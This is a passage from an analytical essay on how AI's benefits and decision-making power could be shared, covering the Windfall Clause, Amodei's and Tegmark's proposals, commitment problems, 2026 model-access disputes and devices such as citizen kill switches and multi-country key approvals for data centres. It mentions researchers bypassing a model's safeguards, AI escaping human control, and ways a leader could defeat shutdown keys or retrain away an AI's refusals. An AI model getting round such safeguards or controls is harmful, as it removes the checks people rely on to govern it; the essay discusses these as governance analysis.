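Suppose, for illustration, that t is 1% and r is 50%. World output is about $115 trillion, so payments begin once a company's profit exceeds $1.15 trillion. A company that made $3 trillion would give away half of the $1.85 trillion above that threshold, or $925 billion. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is about $116 each. This would raise the income of someone on $1,000 a year by about 12%, but it is far from abundance. To pay everyone $2 million on these terms, the company would have to make over $32 quadrillion a year, about 280 times current world output, and it would keep slightly more than half.

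The clause shares the company's income but leaves the company in charge of its AI. It could also give recipients a reason to want the company to stay dominant. If a regulator split it into five companies that made $600 billion each, all five would fall below the trigger and owe nothing, unless the clause covered their combined profits. Recipients who wanted control divided among five companies would then have to give up their $116 to get it.

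### The wider range of options

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, surveys what countries could share and why. It describes three approaches: sharing resources for developing AI, such as computing power and data; giving people access to finished systems; and transferring part of the proceeds, for instance through cash payments or shares in AI companies.

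Some people support sharing AI's benefits to promote economic growth in poorer countries, some to help those countries shape their own technology, and some to advance a leading state's foreign policy. Cash can promote growth, but it does much less to help countries shape their technology, because a country can become rich from foreign AI and still have little influence over how the technology develops.

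The motives can also conflict. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use benefits to push a weaker one into policies against its interests. They note that this is a danger to anyone who wants weaker countries to govern themselves, but may attract a government that wants influence. They recommend including poorer countries in decisions about AI governance, and suggest that the United Nations could host discussions about sharing. Taking part in a discussion gives a country less influence than a vote would, but it does allow the country to object.

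| Proposal | Income | Products | The technology itself | A share in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Faster growth in poor countries; perhaps a basic income | Medicines and AI services | Rivals lose access to chips; no firm offer to others | Democracies set the terms; no vote for countries that join later |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Taxes and philanthropy | Defence and intelligence tools for democracies | No chips for China | Legal limits on governments and companies; a general call to give away power |
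| Amodei, June 2026 | Basic income or capital accounts, with coordination among members | New drugs and other benefits, mainly for members | Chips and chip-making machines for members | Members govern themselves; no stated rule for joint decisions |
| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Aid, payments to citizens, investment funds | Monitored access, often to older or narrower models | Limited computing power, data and expertise | Mostly advisory seats; real power if a state can bargain for it |
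| Windfall Clause, 2020 | A share of very large profits | None | None | None over the AI |
| Dennis and colleagues, survey of options | Cash, company shares or a global fund | Applications and cheaper access | Computing power, data, talent and open models | Representation for poorer countries in governance |

These proposals share decision-making power least of all. None commits the leader to a vote in which outsiders could overrule it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* comes closest, because it accepts that the United States might have to give another state some control over its most advanced models.

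### Why someone might want a leader first

Someone who wants power over AI to be widely shared could still support letting one developer lead first, as a safe way to get there. If two developers are level, either one falls behind if it stops to test its systems. A developer with a 12-month lead can spend nine months on testing and still be three months ahead. Giving its chips and models to everyone would eliminate that lead. This is a good reason to share income before technology, and to share the rest roughly when the leader has learned to make the systems safe.

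The alternative leader might also be worse. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If somebody is going to have that advantage, people in a third country have reason to prefer a coalition that offers them medicine and has to face its own voters. They would have no vote under either leader, but a dictatorship might share nothing and export its surveillance methods. A balance of power might not protect everyone either. Amodei fears that several rival powers could each use AI to repress their own people permanently.

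*Sharing the AI Windfall* uses the Marshall Plan to argue that a leader could have selfish reasons to share. After the Second World War, the United States paid to rebuild Western Europe and gained allies and trading partners. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because the United States needed customers and soldiers, while a leader with sufficiently capable AI might need neither.

Finally, one coalition could deliver the benefits before the whole world could agree on a plan. Governments spent a decade negotiating inspections for the treaty that bans biological weapons, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. If a similar negotiation over AI delayed new medicines by ten years, many people would die waiting for them. This argument carries great weight on the absolute-welfare view.

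But the argument from speed conflicts with the argument from safety. The more of its lead a leader uses for testing, the later it delivers the riches, so supporters can't count both advantages in full.

### The race as the danger

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the leader would never get the chance to share. *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei, argues that if Western countries race to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too, that both will then neglect safety, and that one of them will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose everything as soon as either one succeeds, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

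If Tegmark is right that humans would lose control of AI, the question of who should receive what hardly arises, because no human controller would be left to share anything. Amodei agrees that AI could escape human control, but he doesn't think this is inevitable, or even that general arguments show it to be probable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author side with Tegmark, arguing that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives.

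Some invented numbers show where the two sides differ. Suppose a neck-and-neck race carries a 30% risk of losing control of AI, and development with enough time for safety carries a 5% risk. If an attempt to take the lead gains enough time in half of all cases and otherwise ends in a neck-and-neck race, the total risk is

½ × 5% + ½ × 30% = 17.5%

If trying to reach an agreement with rivals worked half the time and otherwise ended in the same race, it would be exactly as risky as trying to lead. The better choice would be whichever was more likely to succeed. Trying to lead could also make an agreement less likely, since a rival that has just lost its supply of chips may not want to negotiate. Tegmark would reject the 5%, because he thinks researchers are so far from being able to control AGI that a lead of a few months, or even a year or two, wouldn't reduce the risk much.

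These risks still have to be weighed against the risk of permanent dictatorship. As one of Tegmark's readers points out, much depends on whether losing control of AI is more likely than permanent dictatorship, and whether it is worse. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 5% and the risk of permanent dictatorship at 50% will want democracies to hurry, while someone who reverses those figures will want everyone to stop.

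Tegmark's own plan is to develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific purposes, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards, but they couldn't build AGI until they could show that it was safe. He thinks tool AI could provide nearly all the benefits that people now hope for, so they would give up little by waiting for AGI.

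Tegmark believes that all of humanity should have a say in its future, but his plan wouldn't give everyone a say. Once the United States and China had adopted safety standards, they would have an incentive to collaborate on "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit". Other countries would then live under rules made by two governments. That could be justified if it avoided extinction, but it shows that Tegmark is willing to accept a good deal of unequal power himself. He objects to the entente mainly because he thinks it would fail.

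### Countries that appear only as recipients

Jordan Ryan objects to who gets to write the rules. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute in reply to Amodei's June essay, Ryan (2026) observes that Amodei mentions the developing world once, as a recipient of benefits that the coalition might choose to hand out. Yet poorer countries may be the most exposed to AI's dangers, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their computer networks have weak defences.

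This is mostly fair. Amodei does hope the whole world will eventually join, so developing countries could become members as well as recipients, but they would join an organisation whose standards others had already set. His 2024 essay discusses poor countries at much greater length and mentions their right to self-determination, but there too he is mainly concerned with how the benefits of AI could reach them.

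Ryan gives two practical reasons for including them. Inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition doesn't trust. And governments are more likely to follow rules they helped write. He proposes that the UN General Assembly begin work on verification, that the most exposed states take a central part in setting standards for testing, and that a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition have authority to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. That would be power sharing, because the body could restrict the leader's own systems.

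Ryan's model is the nuclear age, when rivals as well as allies joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That model is less equal than he implies. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a commitment by the five to pursue disarmament. More than half a century later, the five still have their weapons. The treaty shows that nearly every country will join an unequal arrangement if it has a say in it and gets something from it, but also that leading countries can keep their advantage for decades after promising to work towards giving it up.

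Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, report that other attempts at benefit sharing have gone badly for the weaker side. Poorer countries have often supplied genetic material for medical research without getting the resulting products, such as those made for pandemics. They fear that sharing AI could also make countries dependent, with each having to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. They suggest that countries with large markets, such as India, could use access to them to bargain for the means to develop AI at home. This could work while AI companies need customers, but in the $2 million scenario the controller pays its recipients, so a large market would give a country no leverage.

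### How each view judges benefits without power

Suppose a coalition of democracies takes the lead in advanced AI, avoids disaster and pays everyone in the world $2 million a year, but keeps every decision about it to itself.

Some sufficientarians think inequality doesn't matter once everyone has enough. If they measure "enough" by money, or by a kind of well-being that doesn't depend on having a say, they have no objection to this outcome. They would object to some of the ways of reaching it. If people below the threshold have the strongest claims, the coalition can't justly withhold medicine from them to pressure their governments. These sufficientarians would therefore find the entente's use of benefits as a reward harder to accept than the coalition's power. Axelsen and Nielsen would reject the outcome itself, since they count political influence as part of having enough.

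If **absolute welfare** is what matters, the coalition should share power only if that would make people's lives go better. Sharing might do that by correcting the coalition's mistakes, or by giving people a say, which they value. Whether a restriction on sharing is right also depends on its results. For example, giving a poor country an AI doctor three generations out of date is right if the newer one could help terrorists make a weapon, but wrong if the only purpose is to keep the country behind.

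How much people lose by having no say depends on what they had before. An American voter has a little influence over AI today and could lose it if the coalition's leaders escaped democratic control. A farmer on $1,000 a year has no such influence to lose, and even a $116 payment would help her. But she might also lose some protection, because her own government would find it harder to defend her against a coalition far stronger than today's.

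**Non-domination.** Under Pettit's theory, the arrangement is wrong from the day the coalition's lead becomes decisive, however much it shares. Some kinds of sharing make the domination worse, because a country that has rebuilt its hospitals and power stations around a model the coalition can switch off is easier to coerce than one that never received the model. Someone who holds this theory should therefore prefer a smaller gift that nobody can take back, such as chips, weights or an endowment, to a larger one that the coalition can withdraw. They might still accept the coalition's lead for a time if the likely alternative was domination by someone harsher.

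Carter's probability view is more favourable to the offer of benefits. The offer doesn't make a country less free, because the country couldn't both oppose the coalition and receive its medicine before the offer either. But the threat of military force does make a country less free if it could once oppose the coalition and keep its independence, and would now probably lose a war for trying. This is true even if the country accepts the deal and no war takes place.

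**Standing as equals.** Anderson would object even if people had a legal right to the payments, because the coalition would still make rules for them without any duty to justify those rules to them.

Kolodny's theory more easily permits a temporary lead, and the need for a safety margin could justify one until others can safely share control. A relational egalitarian could support a coalition that led for perhaps ten years and was then bound to give every country a vote on the rules for AI. She would find it much harder to support Amodei's coalition, which would admit new members as they met its standards but has no deadline for giving the others a say. A country that joined after thirty years would have lived all that time under rules it had no part in making, even if its people had been rich for most of it.

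## Whether a leader could be held to its promise to share

A country or company that wants to lead in AI will make its promises to share while it still needs other people's chips, electricity, money and cooperation. The largest payments would fall due later, when the AI had made it rich and it might no longer need any of them. Economists call this a commitment problem. Someone would gain now by binding herself to do something later, but when the time comes she will have no reason to do it.

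### Why elites shared the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used the commitment problem to explain how democracy spread. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they asked why the rich in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote when they could have offered them money. They answered that the threat of revolution was temporary. The poor might organise in a bad year, but once the threat passed, the rich could cut the payments they had promised. The poor knew this, so a promise of money wouldn't satisfy them. The vote was more convincing because it also gave them a say over taxes in later years, when there was no threat of revolution.

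In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, people who can always threaten the elite have less need of the vote, because the elite has to keep paying them. They think this helps explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance before its workers gained control of the government. People whose power is temporary have the most to gain from trading it for a lasting say. Other countries' power over a leader in AI is probably temporary, since it depends on what the leader still has to buy from them.

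Some historians give other reasons for the nineteenth-century reforms, such as parties competing for new voters. But the commitment problem can arise even if they are right.

### A promise in two periods

Suppose a leader needs chips and electricity from other countries to build an AI in the first period. In the second period, the AI will produce 200 units of wealth, and the leader promises half of it to those countries. If they refuse to help, both sides keep using today's technology.

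| What happens | Leader's wealth | Others' wealth |
|---|---|---|
| The others refuse to help | 20 | 20 |
| They help, and the leader keeps its promise | 100 | 100 |
| They help, and the leader breaks its promise | 200 | 0 |

By the second period the leader has its chips. If it cares only about its own wealth, it will break the promise, because breaking it yields 200 units and keeping it yields 100. The others foresee this and refuse to help, so everyone ends up with 20. The leader ends up with 80 units less than if the others could trust its promise. It can't fix this by paying in advance, since most of the wealth doesn't exist yet.

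Now suppose the others have a device that can stop the AI. If the leader paid them nothing, they would lose nothing by stopping it, so the leader would rather pay. But it might offer them 1 unit instead of 100, since they would still prefer 1 to nothing. A veto therefore secures some payment, while a vote on the amount can secure the full half. Even someone who cares only about riches has a reason to want power sharing here, because without it the others may never become rich.

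The others might help without any such device. If they think there is a 30% chance that the leader is honest, they can expect 30 units on average from helping, which is better than 20, so they would be right to accept despite a 70% chance of getting nothing. So even if many countries had joined a leader, that wouldn't prove its promise was reliable.

Threatening to strike wouldn't help much, because in Restrepo's model a strike costs the economy only what human work adds. If that were $50,000 per person, a selfish controller would accept the strike rather than pay each person $2 million.

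A little goodwill would change the result because, as Herd and Alexander argued, a small part of a vast fortune could make everyone rich. Bostrom (2025) makes the same point in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* but doesn't rely on it, partly because generous people might change after such a transformation. The commitment problem is therefore less serious for people who care only about riches if they can count on at least one rich person to stay generous.

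### Access to the best models in 2026

Two disputes in 2026 show how access to AI can depend on somebody else's decision, even before any leader can do without customers.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners for defence against cyberattacks. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

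The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and have it find weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was fair, transparent and based on technical facts.

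America's allies had no such process to turn to either. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that nobody would buy them if "you can just flip the switch" overnight. Semafor reported that the European Union saw the order as proof that it needed "technological sovereignty", and that Canada's leader warned against relying on a few American companies. At the G7 summit that week, Macron asked the United States to share its best AI and said France would spend more on its own in case cooperation failed, according to a report in Newsday (2026).

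The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). American organisations regained access first. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, the government lifted them on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious use. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

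The allies' protests may have helped, but the settlement was between the company and its own government. Foreign users got their access back without gaining any right to keep it. The case is only weak evidence about how a leader would treat a promise of riches, because the interruption was short, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the government gave a security reason. Macron could also threaten to take his country's business elsewhere, which recipients in the $2 million scenario couldn't do.

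The second dispute was between companies. In August SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, and the change of owner allowed OpenAI to end its contract to supply Cursor with models. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would do so on 12 November. It also refused to supply new models in the meantime. According to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because two companies that now belonged to SpaceX had broken them before.

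Cursor was in a much stronger position than Anthropic's foreign users. It had 76 days' notice, and OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic. Within hours, Anthropic offered it more capacity. Users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts for some features, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains.

OpenAI let the November deadline pass, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that widened access and added stronger protections on how the models could be used (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026); Grok Build is Cursor's new name). It gave no reason. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a guess by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling its shares to the public. If so, OpenAI maintained access because it needed SpaceX as a customer, and a leader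 that succeeded in AI might no longer need its customers.

### Five ways to bind a leader

Other countries or citizens would have to get any way to hold the leader to its promise while the leader still needed them, because afterwards it would have no reason to agree to one.

| Device | Does it secure the riches? | Does it remove arbitrary power? | How could a leader undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens own capital | Better than yearly payments do, while courts protect property | Only if ownership brings real control | Dilute, tax or seize the shares |
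| Open global investment | For those who can buy shares | Partly, and mostly for the wealthy | Expropriate foreigners, or win over enough countries to keep the AI running |
| Votes in a joint project | Yes, if the votes cover payments | Yes for members, if they can enforce the votes | Seize the computers or copy the model |
| A second AI programme | A minimum, but no share of the leader's wealth | Much of the leader's power over members | Cut off chips or pull further ahead |
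| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Only if the law requires payment | Partly, depending on who makes the law | Change the law, retrain the AI or replace it |

### Capital that citizens own

A leader can end an income just by not paying it, but it has to break or change the law to stop dividends from shares that citizens own. Trammell and Ho ask why a state should give people capital when people could buy it with cash payments from the state. One of their answers is that people may save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Another is that widespread ownership protects everybody. If your neighbours all sell their shares to the leader, you become easier to ignore even if you keep yours. That is a reason to restrict sales, though doing so also limits what people can do with their own property.

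A leader could make citizens' shares less valuable without taking any away. Suppose citizens hold half of a company's shares. If the leader doubles the number of shares and keeps all the new ones, the citizens' holding falls to a quarter and their dividends fall by half. Trammell and Ho mention that minority shareholders could have a veto over certain changes. A veto would prevent the dilution as long as a court enforced it, but the court would need more power than the company to do so.

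The "kill switch" doesn't need a court to enforce it, because a leader would gain nothing by seizing machines that a citizen could disable. The switch protects her income better than a share certificate does, but it gives her no say over the leader's own machines. It also lets an angry or careless owner shut down something that other people need, such as part of a power grid.

Trammell and Ho think ordinary payments might last too, because rich people could make one another keep paying. Each pays taxes partly because the others support a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats. This works when there are many owners, but a single controller has no peers to punish it.

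### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom would use ordinary company law. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. In one version, there is a single American company, and no foreign country may hold more than perhaps 20% of it. The United States would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom hopes that shareholders in every country, including powerful Americans, would defend the company's property rights because their own money was at stake.

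The shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote and a Class C share has 1,000. If investors held 900 million Class A shares and the founders held one million Class C shares, the founders would have 53% of the votes with about 0.1% of the shares. The rest of the world could receive nearly all the profits and still never win a vote. Bostrom says profits and votes should ideally both be widely spread, but his model would permit this arrangement.

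He also suggests a technical safeguard. A group of countries would each hold a secret key, and the company's data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending approval. Suppose there are nine countries and the data centres need four approvals. Any six could then shut the data centres down by withholding theirs. But the host country could break its promise to five of the nine and keep paying the other four, whose approvals would be enough. It could also remove the approval requirement, or move the model to computers without it, unless the other countries could detect this and respond in time.

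Bostrom's model would spread ownership more evenly than a project run by the US government. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90–0.92 for the world's shares today. A project owned equally by all Americans, and only by them, would score about 0.96. He accepts that each person in a poor country would still have very little influence unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

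The host government could still block products, halt development for safety reasons and restrict sales abroad. The June order was a restriction of this kind, and owning Anthropic shares wouldn't have given a French investor access to Fable 5. Bostrom's model protects the investor's profits better than it protects her from the host's decisions. The model's promises would also be only as firm as the law behind them. In Alaska, a formula in a statute didn't stop a governor from halving residents' dividend. Bostrom intends the model for the transition to superintelligence, and expects that people will need a different form of government afterwards.

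### Votes in a joint project

If several states owned an AI project together, they could vote on what it did as well as on who got the money. Such a vote comes closest to what Acemoglu and Robinson describe. How well it protected the other states from the leader would depend on the voting rule. Suppose the leader has 40% of the votes and the others have 60% between them. Under simple majority rule, the others can outvote the leader if they agree. If decisions need two-thirds, neither side can pass anything without the other. A two-thirds rule would therefore protect the others if the project needed approval before using AI in a new way, but not if it could go ahead unless a vote stopped it.

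Intelsat, the organisation that built a worldwide satellite network, is an encouraging precedent for a leader sharing decisions. Bostrom describes how its member countries voted largely in proportion to their investment and use, while a second chamber gave each country one vote. The United States dominated it at first, but other countries gradually gained power. However, a leader with advanced AI might not keep needing its partners as the United States did, since a satellite network is of little use without ground stations and customers in other countries.

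Joint ownership also doesn't settle who controls the computers. If they are all in one country, its government could send in the police, copy the model and continue alone. Spreading them across several countries would make that harder, though a single copy of the model might be enough to start again. Bostrom also thinks an international project might be slow and would struggle to keep its secrets with staff from all over the world. If the model were stolen, it could end up with someone who had made no promise to share.

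### A second programme

Other countries could avoid depending on the leader instead of trying to bind it. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) proposed that middle-sized economies build advanced AI together. They argued, seven months before the June order, that if these countries instead adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can cut them off or withhold its best systems, and that if they don't, they fall behind economically and militarily.

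Abecassis and colleagues put American computing capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a leading AI chip, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined. They expect the cost of a leading computing cluster to rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028, but warn that such projections are unreliable. The European Union plans to have five centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together these would have several times the capacity those six countries had in 2025, but the United States will also have expanded by then.

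They think the programme could succeed without matching American spending, by pooling resources and betting on new methods. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of them work in the United States now, and it isn't clear how many would leave.

A second programme would give the others something to live on if the leader broke its promise, though it wouldn't make the leader share. In the two-period example, if the leader kept all 200 units and the others' own AI produced 50, they would have 50 instead of nothing. They would also be harder to coerce, as long as their AI was good enough to defend them. Citizens of member countries would still need a say over their own governments, and people in non-member countries might just be controlled by two powers instead of one.

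The leader could undo much of this by withholding hardware. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the programme would need American chips, at least at first. The United States could refuse to sell them, and the programme's existing chips would gradually become outdated. A serious rival would also reduce the leader's safety margin, which might lead both to test their systems less.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

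Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. Their refusals could partly replace those of the clerks, police and soldiers who might once have disobeyed a ruler. If the law entitled each person to $2 million a year, such an AI would refuse an official's order to withhold the money from his critics.

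The protection depends on who makes the law. Anthropic complied with the June order because it was a legal directive, so an AI built to follow American law would presumably have complied too. Kuwait's government took people's citizenship by decree. A leader who could issue new laws alone would barely be restricted, while one who needed a legislature's consent and had to obey the courts would be restricted more. Foreigners would be protected only if the law covered them.

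A government also chooses which AI systems it uses. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and began looking for other suppliers, and Anthropic went to court. Anthropic set these limits itself, and some may go further than the law does, but a government could respond to law-following AI in the same way. To prevent this, a requirement that AI follow the law would have to cover every system the government could buy or build.

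Even then, a developer might be able to remove the refusals. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic believes that nobody can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass. If the leader's own engineers can retrain the AI in secret, other people are protected only as long as those engineers refuse. People would be better protected if courts or several rival bodies had to approve any change and outsiders could check which version was running.
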